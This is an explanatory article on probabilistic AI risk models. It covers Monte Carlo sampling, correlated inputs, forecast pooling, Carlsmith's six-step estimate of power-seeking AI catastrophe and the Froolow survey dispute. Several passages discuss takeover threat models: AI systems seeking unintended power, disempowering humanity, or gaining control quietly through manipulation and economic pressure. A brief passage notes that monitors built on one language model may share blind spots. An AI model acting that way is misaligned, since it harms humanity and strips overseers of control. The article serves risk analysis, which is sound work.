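# How correlated inputs, tail assumptions and expert pooling shape probabilistic AI risk models

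## How a probabilistic AI risk model turns uncertain inputs into a forecast

A probabilistic AI risk model is a set of equations that turns uncertain quantities, such as the pace of AI progress or the success rate of a cyberattack, into a probability, a date or a sum of money. Researchers build such models because most of the events in question have never happened, so their probability can't be estimated from how often they occurred in the past. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modeling as both laying out the causal steps that lead from a source of risk to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm is.

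Such models come in four main kinds. The first, like Joe Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, lists the events that must all occur for a catastrophe to happen and multiplies their probabilities. Timelines models estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, usually by extending a measured trend. Takeoff models estimate how long AI will take to go from automating AI research or coding to far exceeding human ability. The AI Futures Model, which a group of forecasters presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), estimates both timelines and takeoff. Misuse models estimate the damage that people misusing AI will do in a year. The nonprofit SaferAI has built several for cyberattacks, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses their results as expected economic damage per year.

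### Inputs and their distributions

An input, or parameter, is any quantity or probability that a model needs and whose value is uncertain. The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, while the simpler alternative proposed in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that changing just one of the 33 could move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049. Only some of the 33 values are supported by data, and the model's forecasters call the rest "intuitive guesses".

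A modeller gives each input a distribution instead of a single value. A distribution is a range of possible values with a probability for each part of the range. An input's marginal distribution is its distribution considered separately from the other inputs. Modellers usually describe it with percentiles. The true value has a 10% chance of lying at or below the 10th percentile and a 90% chance of lying at or below the 90th. The 50th percentile is the median, and the true value is equally likely to fall on either side of it. The mean, by contrast, is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

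Outputs have distributions too, and there the gap between median and mean can be large. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, put the full automation of coding at mid-2032 in the median, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The early side of that forecast is five years wide and the late side more than fifty. Whatever shape the distribution has between those three points, its mean cannot fall before 2035, because the late tail drags it there. And if there is any chance at all that the milestone never arrives, the date has no mean, while the median is unharmed. This is why timelines forecasters quote medians. (The dates have since moved. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the median of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.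 In a later 2026 update AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again.)

Decisionmakers usually want the mean when they forecast damage. Suppose attacks of some type cost $1 million in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The median annual cost is $1 million, but the mean is about $11 million, nearly all of it from the one bad year. An insurer who set premiums by the median would go bankrupt.

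Lifland's figures also show that a forecaster's opinion can differ from a model's output. With Lifland's own inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland manually moved both dates later, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that its equations leave out. Such doubt about a model's equations and steps is called structural uncertainty, and distributions over the inputs don't capture it.

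### Monte Carlo simulation

With two or three inputs a person can list every combination of values and work out the answer for each. With 33 that is hopeless, so modellers sample. Monte Carlo simulation, a technique from the 1940s, goes as follows:

1. Decide which inputs are uncertain, and fix the rest at single values.
2. Give each uncertain input a marginal distribution, from data or from expert judgement, and decide how the inputs vary together.
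3. Draw one value for every input at random, in accordance with those choices.
4. Put the values into the equations and record the output.
5. Go back to step 3, several thousand times.

The recorded outputs form the forecast. If 2,600 of 10,000 runs reach a milestone before 2030, the forecast probability is 26%. The median is the middle date when the runs are sorted by date. Outside AI, SKB, the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste, likewise treats the spread of outputs as a measure of how uncertain a system's predicted behaviour is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies almost exactly this procedure to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each draw fixes one value for every input, and the rest of the calculation is deterministic.

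Sampling adds its own error. If the exact probability of an output is $p$, the share of $N$ draws that show it will typically be off by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With 10,000 draws, the error for a probability of 25% is about 0.4 percentage points, which is negligible. For a probability of 0.1%, the error is about 0.03 points, roughly a third of the probability being estimated. Rare outcomes therefore need far more draws than common ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends that the agency's risk assessors run more simulations than they think necessary and check that both the centre and the tail of the output stabilise as the number of simulations grows.

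Running more draws reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct mistakes made in step 2. Most published work focuses on the first half of that step, the marginal distributions, but the second half, the dependence between inputs, can matter just as much.

### The same marginals, three forecasts

In a simple invented example, an AI milestone is either 8 or 12 doublings away on some measure of ability, and each doubling takes either 4 or 6 months. Each of these four values has a 50% chance. The wait is the number of doublings times the length of each, so it is 32 months (8 × 4), 48 months (8 × 6 or 12 × 4) or 72 months (12 × 6).

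The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that the inputs may take together. The marginal distributions alone do not determine these probabilities. If the inputs are independent, so that learning one would not change what to expect of the other, each of the four combinations has a 25% chance. If they rise together, 8 always goes with 4 and 12 with 6. If they move in opposite directions, 8 goes with 6 and 12 with 4.

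| How the inputs vary | 32 months | 48 months | 72 months | Mean wait | Chance of arrival within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50 months | 25% |
| Together | 50% | 0% | 50% | 52 months | 50% |
| Oppositely | 0% | 100% | 0% | 48 months | 0% |

All three rows have the same marginal distributions, but the chance that the milestone arrives within three years is one in four, one in two, or zero. The mean barely changes, so a reader who looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that dependence matters little.

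The algebra is short. Write $q$ for the probability that both inputs take their low values. Since each input has even chances, both must also be high with probability $q$, and each of the two mixed combinations gets $\tfrac{1}{2}-q$. So the marginals leave exactly one number free, anywhere between 0 and ½, and that number is the probability of arrival within three years. Correlation, the usual measure of dependence, equals $4q-1$ here and runs from −1 to 1. The mean follows from a general rule for products,

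$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{cov}(X,Y),$$

where $E$ stands for the mean and the covariance, $\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)$, is the correlation multiplied by the spreads (standard deviations) of the two inputs. In the example those spreads are 2 doublings and 1 month, so the covariance can add or subtract at most 2 months from a mean of 50.

The number of doublings needed and the time each one takes could plausibly be correlated in either direction. AI research may be harder than it looks, in which case more doublings are needed and each takes longer. This is a common cause, a single fact that makes several inputs high or low together. Alternatively, developers may have learned to train for the test. Scores then double quickly, but more doublings separate a good score from real ability, so one input is low when the other is high. The modeller has to judge which explanation is closer to the truth,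 because drawing the two inputs separately assumes that neither applies.

The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. For 33 inputs with two possible values each, the marginals consist of 33 numbers, but a full joint distribution needs about 8.6 billion. That is too many to estimate one by one, so every large model relies on some shortcut. The simplest is to assume the inputs are independent. Another is to add the common cause as an input, such as an attacker's skill, and let several steps depend on it. A third is to use a copula, which Touzet and colleagues describe as a function that separates the marginal distributions from the structure of their dependence. The modeller keeps the marginals and chooses a pattern that links them. The three rows of the table are three such patterns. In the AI Futures Model, the forecasters specified correlations between the inputs that govern how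 fast AI improves at coding and those that govern how fast it improves at choosing research directions.

Other fields have long treated accounting for dependence between inputs as standard practice. Under the 1997 rules, EPA assessors must discuss any moderate or strong dependence between inputs, account for it in the analysis, and state its effect on the output. Where they suspect dependence but lack the data to measure it, they should report the results under a range of assumptions. Work on AI lags behind, and Touzet and colleagues criticize the public literature on quantifying AI risk for tending to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events.

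### Ignorance and chance

An input can be uncertain in two ways, which are easy to confuse in a simulation. It may have a definite value that nobody knows, which risk analysts call epistemic uncertainty, or outcomes may differ from case to case or from year to year, which they call aleatory uncertainty. Further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can only help analysts describe aleatory uncertainty more accurately.

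An invented example shows why a modeller should separate uncertainty about a rate from the chance variation that remains once the rate is known. Suppose a criminal group will make ten attacks next year, and each is known to have a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. The expected number of successes is one, and the chance of at least one is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Now suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the group's methods never work, and a 50% chance that each attack has a 20% chance of success. The average success rate and the expected number of successes are unchanged, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45%. In years with at least one success, the average number of successes is higher than in the first case. Uncertainty about the shared success rate acts as a common cause that makes the attacks dependent on one another, even though they are independent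 once the rate is known.

A published range can reflect uncertainty about a model's inputs, chance variation from year to year, or both, and readers need to know which. In the simulation that Murray and colleagues run, all the randomness comes from uncertainty about the inputs. The width of their output range therefore reflects how unsure the experts are about average damage, and it is narrower than the range of damage that a particular year might bring. A simulation can include both kinds of randomness by nesting one loop inside another. The outer loop draws the unknown rates, and for each set of rates the inner loop simulates many years of chance events. Murray and colleagues mention this design as a possible extension but leave it out to keep the model simple.

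### Odds, and two ways to average forecasts

Where data are scarce the inputs come from people, and people disagree. Combining several forecasts into one is called pooling. The obvious rule is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

The main rival works with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1:9 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4:1. To take the geometric mean of odds, multiply the forecasters' odds together, take the $n$-th root, and convert the result back to a probability:

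$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

Averaging the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing, and some writers use that name.

In an example from the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1:99 and 1:9, is about 1:30, which gives a pooled probability of 3.2%. *Aggregating forecasts* uses two forecasts of rain, 80% and 99%. Their arithmetic mean is 89.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 95.2%. In both cases, the geometric mean of odds gives a result closer to the more confident forecast, the one nearer to 0 or 1.

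Pooling forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds ensures that the chances of rain and of a dry day add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities may seem simpler, but for the two rain forecasts it gives an 89.0% chance of rain and a 4.5% chance of a dry day, which add up to only 93.5%.

The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds both combine forecasts of 40% and 60% into 50%. The choice of rule matters when forecasts are lopsided and far apart. In an extreme case, if one forecaster out of twenty answers 0% and the other nineteen answer 50%, the arithmetic mean is 47.5% and the geometric mean of odds is zero.

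## Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the standard example of a forecast made by multiplying probabilities. It splits one possible catastrophe into six steps and assigns each a probability conditional on all the earlier ones. In this catastrophe, people build AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, and by 2070 people permanently lose control to these systems. The systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make plans, and they model the world well enough to work out how gaining power would help those plans.

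| Step, by 2070 | Probability given all earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek such power, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
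| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and treats it as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without every step occurring. For instance, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

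In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to above 10%, without restating the six inputs. The total about doubles, to 10%, if each of the first five numbers rises by a seventh of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 74%. A reader who now regards the first two steps as certain gets nearly the same figure, 9.9%, from Carlsmith's other four numbers. Leaving those four unchanged isn't quite right, though, because they cover arrival dates up to 2070, and a reader who learns that the systems arrive early also learns that there is less time to prepare.

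### When multiplying is exact

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. Multiplying it by the probability of A therefore gives the probability of both, whatever the connection between them. The same goes for six steps:

$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_6) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\,P(A_3\mid A_1\cap A_2)\cdots P(A_6\mid A_1\cap\dots\cap A_5),$$

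where $\cap$ means "and". Nothing in this formula assumes independence. If the steps share a cause, the later conditional probabilities already include its effect. The answer goes wrong when someone supplies numbers of another kind, typically a guess about step five made from the world as it looks today instead of from a world in which steps one to four have come true.

An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose an argument has six steps, each with a 60% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance of all six is $0.6^6$, or 4.7%. Now suppose that there are two kinds of world, equally likely. In one kind each step has a 90% chance, and in the other each has a 30% chance. Every step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all six is now

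$$\tfrac12(0.9^6) + \tfrac12(0.3^6) = 26.6\%.$$

A forecaster who wrote down 60% six times would have every marginal probability right and the total too low by a factor of nearly six. The correct conditional numbers climb, because each success is evidence about which kind of world this is:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given all earlier steps | 60% | 75% | 84% | 88% | 89% | 90% |

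After three successes, the chance of being in the favourable kind of world has risen from 50% to 96%. The right probability for the sixth step in this example is 90%, though few people would feel comfortable writing a number that high so far into a speculative argument.

What if the forecaster knows the six marginal probabilities and nothing at all about dependence? Then the total can lie anywhere within limits that mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit is simple: six things can't all happen more often than the least likely of them does, so here the total is at most 60%. It reaches 60% if the steps always succeed or fail together. For the lower limit, count failures. Each step fails in 40% of cases. The chance that at least one fails is largest when the failures never overlap, and then it is the sum of the separate chances. Six times 40% is more than 100%, so the failures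 can cover every case and the total can be zero. In general, for steps with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$,

$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1+\dots+p_n-(n-1)\bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{all happen})\;\le\;\min(p_1,\dots,p_n).$$

So if six steps each have a 60% probability, the probability that all six happen can be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Assuming independence gives 4.7%, but that isn't necessarily the cautious choice. The range narrows when every step is likely. At 95% each, the probability that all six happen is between 70% and 95%.

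Carlsmith met the same problem when he tested his own estimate. Using low values for all the premises gave about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. The range narrowed somewhat when he drew the probabilities from distributions instead, but he warned that this sampling misses some correlations. If the draws are independent, six high values seldom occur in the same run. They would occur together much more often if one mistaken belief, such as how well institutions react to danger, had lowered several of the estimates.

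### Safeguards that fail together

Independence gives too low an answer in the example above because a catastrophe requires every step. For an outcome that needs only one of several events, the error has the opposite sign. The algebra for two events makes this plain. The chance that at least one happens is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both do:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cap B).$$

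If two events each have a fixed chance of happening, dependence that raises the chance of both happening lowers the chance of at least one happening by the same amount. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six routes could each lead to a disaster with a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 47%. That chance falls to 10% if either all of them do or none do, and rises to 60% if no two can do so together.

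A single argument can contain both structures. Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power, so it is an "at least one" claim. If the systems are all copies of one model and behave alike, the chance that any of them goes wrong is lower, other things being equal. Dependence between the fourth and fifth steps still raises the chance that both occur. Whether correlation raises the risk therefore depends on which events must coincide for the harm to occur.

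With safeguards the harm occurs when all of them fail. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000. Nuclear engineers distrust this calculation, and their simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into private ones and shared ones, and β is the shared fraction. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, defines it, a common cause brings down every component in the group at once. With β at 10%, a shared failure happens 0.1% of the time and each safeguard fails by itself 0.9% of the time, so the chance that both fail is about

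$$0.001 + 0.009^2 = 0.00108,$$

or 0.11%. That is eleven times the independent figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared cause. A third safeguard of the same kind would bring the risk down only to 0.10%, whereas under independence it would cut it a hundredfold. The answer also depends heavily on β itself: a shared fraction of 1% gives 0.02%, and one of 30% gives 0.30%.

Reactor analysts adopted this model gradually, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) recounts. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large probabilistic study of American reactors, used a "square root method" in selected cases. This method takes the geometric mean of two probabilities of joint failure, one assuming that failures are independent and the other that they always coincide. For the two safeguards above,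 it gives 0.1%. A 1976 study of gas-cooled reactors used the beta factor for all redundant active components and estimated it from operating experience. As late as 1984, however, a study of the Oconee plant in South Carolina left out common-cause failures entirely, and one of the British Sizewell design used cutoff probabilities and varied them arbitrarily.

In records from 1972 to 1981, analysts classified 2,654 events involving breakers, diesel generators, valves and pumps, and 113 of them, about 4%, were common-cause events. Despite this small share, dependent failures consistently dominated plant risk, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because redundancy had made coincidences of independent failures so rare. In the mid-1980s, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency feedwater system at a German plant. Once the teams had settled the qualitative analysis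 and interpreted the data the same way, their choice among the established common-cause models made little difference. Most of the uncertainty came from collecting and interpreting the data.

Nuclear risk assessments still model common-cause failures, mostly with successors of the beta factor. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures as important contributors to risk in today's assessments. The newer models can represent a cause that disables only two of three components. Someone who models AI safeguards can use the same equations, but has far less operating experience from which to estimate the fraction of failures that share a cause. Two monitoring systems built on the same language model presumably share some blind spots. Experiments are needed to find out whether they share 5% or 50% of them, and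 assuming independence sets that figure to zero.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people are so bad at estimating conditional probabilities that they should stop multiplying long chains of them. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

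The two-worlds example above has the same pattern. Before anything has happened, a forecaster who treats the steps as independent gives the last two a joint chance of 36%. After four successes, the correct figure is 80%. Silver knew that the probabilities should be conditional. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that people change their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprise than when it really happens. For example, someone who only supposes that Trump has won the early states still thinks of him as the weak candidate of the previous summer.

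Arbital lists further problems with the method. Forecasters overlook alternative routes that bypass a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so multiplying enough stages can drive any estimate towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more. Training against overconfidence makes this worse because it teaches people to distrust the 90% answers that are often right for late stages. Yudkowsky concludes that staged multiplication is "a doomed methodology".

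In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made this criticism of Carlsmith. If people give each of $n$ steps about even odds to look reasonably uncertain, the product is near $1/2^n$ whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, and Soares suspects that it largely reflects the number of steps.

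Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, which provides a partial test of this. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. If the number of premises had determined the answer, halving it should have raised the product. The test is weak, though, because Carlsmith was used to the six-premise version and deliberately kept his numbers consistent with it. Soares got 77% from three premises (85%, 95% and 95%) and about 69% from six, and he attributes the gap to the fallacy affecting his own numbers. Eight points is a real effect, but the two men are 72 points apart on the three-premise version, and most of that must be disagreement about AI. They disagree most about the last premise, that misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity, which Carlsmith puts at 20% and Soares at 95%. They differ much less about when the technology will arrive.

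Soares's deeper objection is about which outcome is treated as requiring every step in a list. Carlsmith's catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. One could just as easily treat survival as the outcome that needs several things to happen. In Soares's illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent at it. If those conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%, though these numbers are not Soares's own estimates. Carlsmith restated the six-step argument in positive terms in an appendix, but this does not answer the objection. A list of ways to survive, any one of which is enough, pushes the chance of survival up just as mechanically as the original list pushes the chance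 of catastrophe down.

Carlsmith replied that the illustration tacitly assumes that humanity needs all three things, and that nobody should be certain of this. A research community of middling competence might solve an easy version of the problem, and some worlds with less than 20 years' warning might come through anyway. More generally, he argued that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. Winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you does require several unrelated events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. Where one factor drives several steps, he would make that factor a premise. If Trump's chances depended on being an unusually effective campaigner, the forecaster should ask directly whether he is one, and then also count the worlds where he wins even if he isn't.

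Nuclear engineers use the same remedy when they model a common cause as a separate event. It works only if someone can name the cause. Carlsmith's candidates were a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in how civilisation responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. The last links the premises only through the forecaster's beliefs. Carlsmith saw no strong physical link between, say, how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives, but one person's judgement may inform a forecaster's view of both, and then an error in that judgement affects both estimates. This dependence still belongs in the calculation because the total expresses the forecaster's beliefs. Carlsmith also conceded that worlds with a trillion dollars of AI damage may be closer to worlds with full disempowerment than his 40% allowed, and he had been considering raising the fifth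 premise for that reason.

Jeff Kaufman had defended the method earlier, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky cited Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works as an egregious example. Kaufman wrote that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said, and that he could see only one main route to a successful revival. He granted that it is hard to update fully on a surprise one has only imagined, and that the first version of his list had so many "other" categories that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he argued that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works better than guessing the overall rate. He also said that two embarrassing examples could not show that the method usually fails.

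He is right about the two examples. Arbital even allows that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people, and one nomination is not enough to show whether 2% was too low. The business comparison is weaker. A company can measure what share of visitors who fill a basket go on to pay, so it gets this conditional probability directly from data. In Carlsmith's argument, someone has to imagine each conditional probability, and Yudkowsky and Soares distrust that use of imagination. Dropping the stages doesn't remove the difficulty, because a forecaster who guesses the probability of the conclusion directly must still account for everything it requires. Carlsmith notes that such a guess can hide how many requirements there are.

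### Two rebuilt versions of the model

Better inputs would not help if the model's structure were wrong. Froolow, a pseudonymous modeller with experience in health economics, argued in 2023 that people had spent too much effort on the numbers in Carlsmith's model and too little on its structure. The model estimates the probability that AI gets through all six steps, but leaves out other events that could happen first, such as a solution to the alignment problem.

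Froolow therefore replaced the chain with a model of which of three outcomes happens first. The first is a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, which requires all of Carlsmith's steps. The second is a complete solution to alignment, and the third is any unrelated disaster that would prevent the other two. The inputs came from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. Froolow kept the probability of each step at its survey average (a companion essay varies those too) and drew only the times at random from the answers, so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure. With the survey's numbers, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% in a Carlsmith-style chain and 6.7% in Froolow's model.

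The survey's median dates explain the drop. Respondents put the catastrophe at about 2054 to 2057 and the solution at 2060, so in a model that uses only the medians, the solution always comes too late. If the dates vary, the solution sometimes comes first. When Froolow moved the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk fell by about half, because alignment researchers had longer to work.

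How often an alignment solution expected after the catastrophe still arrives first depends on whether the two dates vary together. In an invented example, the catastrophe is due in 2045 or 2065 and the solution in 2050 or 2070, all with even chances. If the dates are independent, the solution comes first a quarter of the time. If faster AI progress brings both forward together, it never does, and drawing the dates separately would overstate how much safety the race structure adds. Froolow acknowledges other limits. The essay treats solving alignment as one event that cuts the risk to zero. Some of the probability removed from AI catastrophe also goes to nuclear war and totalitarian rule, so the chance of a good outcome rises by less than the headline suggests.

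The second rebuild keeps the chain and adds a separate estimate of the risk. Members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project put Carlsmith's six steps into Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams, and published an interactive version. Users can enter their own probabilities or those of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median overall probability was about 9%, but they disagreed very widely. Users then enter how much risk they would infer from outside considerations alone, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, the reliability of long-range forecasts, and the precedent of humans displacing other species. The program combines the two estimates using weights the user picks.

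Those weights can matter as much as any of the six steps. If, for example, the chain gave 10% and the outside view gave 1%, a simple weighted average would be 7.75% with three times as much weight on the chain and 5.5% with equal weights. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights. A separate term for the outside view makes sense because doubt about abstract arguments for catastrophe is a common cause that affects all six steps, and it is better to enter it once than to lower every step a little. But Carlsmith had already tried to allow for such doubts when choosing his six numbers, so combining them with an outside view counts some of the same scepticism twice.

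The Analytica version still treats the six steps as independent. Its builders fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise, and they acknowledged that the true covariances are probably not zero. Workshop participants also found that the later steps cover very different situations. Even if alignment is hard, some developers may have trustworthy systems that help defend against the rest. In other scenarios, early accidents have already provoked a strong response, or AI has advanced too quickly for anyone to respond. A single probability for the fourth step must average over all of these, and the fifth must average over whichever of them produced a trillion dollars of damage. Participants doubted that this threshold suits every kind of takeover. An AI that gained control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might never cause a trillion-dollar disaster before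 taking over, and the product of the six steps would leave that route out.

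## Mixing different people's estimates: the Dissolving AI Risk dispute

Carlsmith estimated all six probabilities himself, so he could check them against one another. When many people answer the same six questions, someone has to combine their answers into one number. Froolow, who later built the race model, did this in an unusual way in a 2022 essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by taking the probability for each step from a different, randomly chosen person. This gave a 1.6% risk of catastrophe, although the same people had averaged 23.2% when asked directly for their overall probability.

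Froolow wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its probabilities. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone invents sufficiently advanced AI, and had said that lowering this to 3% would lead to a major change of direction. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts. He based the questions on Carlsmith's steps, but assumed the technology would be invented and added a step to separate loss of control from deliberate misuse.

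| Step, given all earlier ones | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use advanced AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
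| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages in this table are geometric means of odds. Froolow simulated each chain of events by picking a respondent at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplying the six answers. The arithmetic mean of 5,000 such products was 9.6%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, the headline figure. About half the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more.

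Froolow concluded that the true risk is probably below 3%, and that people who worry about AI overestimate it because they neglect how uncertain each step is. The proposed mechanism is that the answers are multiplied together, so a low answer shrinks the product and a high answer can't raise it again. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves it unchanged.

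### A method from the Fermi paradox

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, had applied this kind of sampling to the question of why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, when the galaxy has so many stars that they ought to be common. The usual way to estimate the number of civilisations is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.

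Their toy example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Replacing each factor with its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, that means 100 expected civilisations and a chance of about $4\times10^{-44}$ that the galaxy is empty. Drawing the nine factors at random instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

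The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but the chance of finding none differs. If the expected number is $N$, that chance is about $e^{-N}$, which is negligible for $N=100$ and close to 1 when $N$ is tiny. Uncertainty about the factors makes tiny values of $N$ fairly common, while a few enormous values keep the average at 100.

Sandberg and colleagues then sampled from the scientific literature, as Froolow later sampled from the survey. They collected published estimates of each Drake factor, picked one at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% of the products were below one. When they replaced the published estimates with their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, the mean was 27 million and the share below one rose to 52%.

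This reasoning doesn't carry over to Carlsmith's chain, where the product is already the probability that the forecaster wants. In the Drake equation the product is a number of civilisations, and the question is whether that number is zero. The question about alien life equivalent to Carlsmith's would be whether intelligent life arises at one particular star. In the toy example the probability of that is one in a billion, with or without the uncertainty.

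Correlation is a problem for both uses. Sandberg and colleagues treat the Drake factors as uncorrelated in their main analysis. They checked two possible physical links between the factors, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found a modest effect. Published estimates can also be correlated because a scientist who is optimistic about one factor may be optimistic about the rest. Sandberg and colleagues note that results in this field seem to depend heavily on the optimism or pessimism of whoever is calculating.

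### What uncertainty does to the mean

When inputs are independent, the covariance term in the rule for products is zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means for any number of inputs. Uncertainty about the steps, however wide, therefore cannot lower the mean by itself. Suppose a chain has two independent steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The product is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, and its mean is 25%, which is 50% times 50%. Three of the four values are well below the mean, which is the pattern Froolow saw in the simulation, but the 81% offsets them.

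Dependence between a person's answers changes the mean. If an optimist answers 10% at both of two steps and a pessimist answers 90% at both, their products are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. That is 16 points above the 25% from multiplying the average answers, and the difference is the covariance of the two answers. With more steps, each additional answer raises the mean above what independence would give if people whose product so far is high also tend to give a high answer at the next step.

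A reader of the essay worked out that the arithmetic mean of Froolow's chains must therefore approach the product of the six questions' arithmetic means, so this average could be calculated without a simulation. The reader asked for that product, which was 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation. Froolow attributed the small gap to missing answers.

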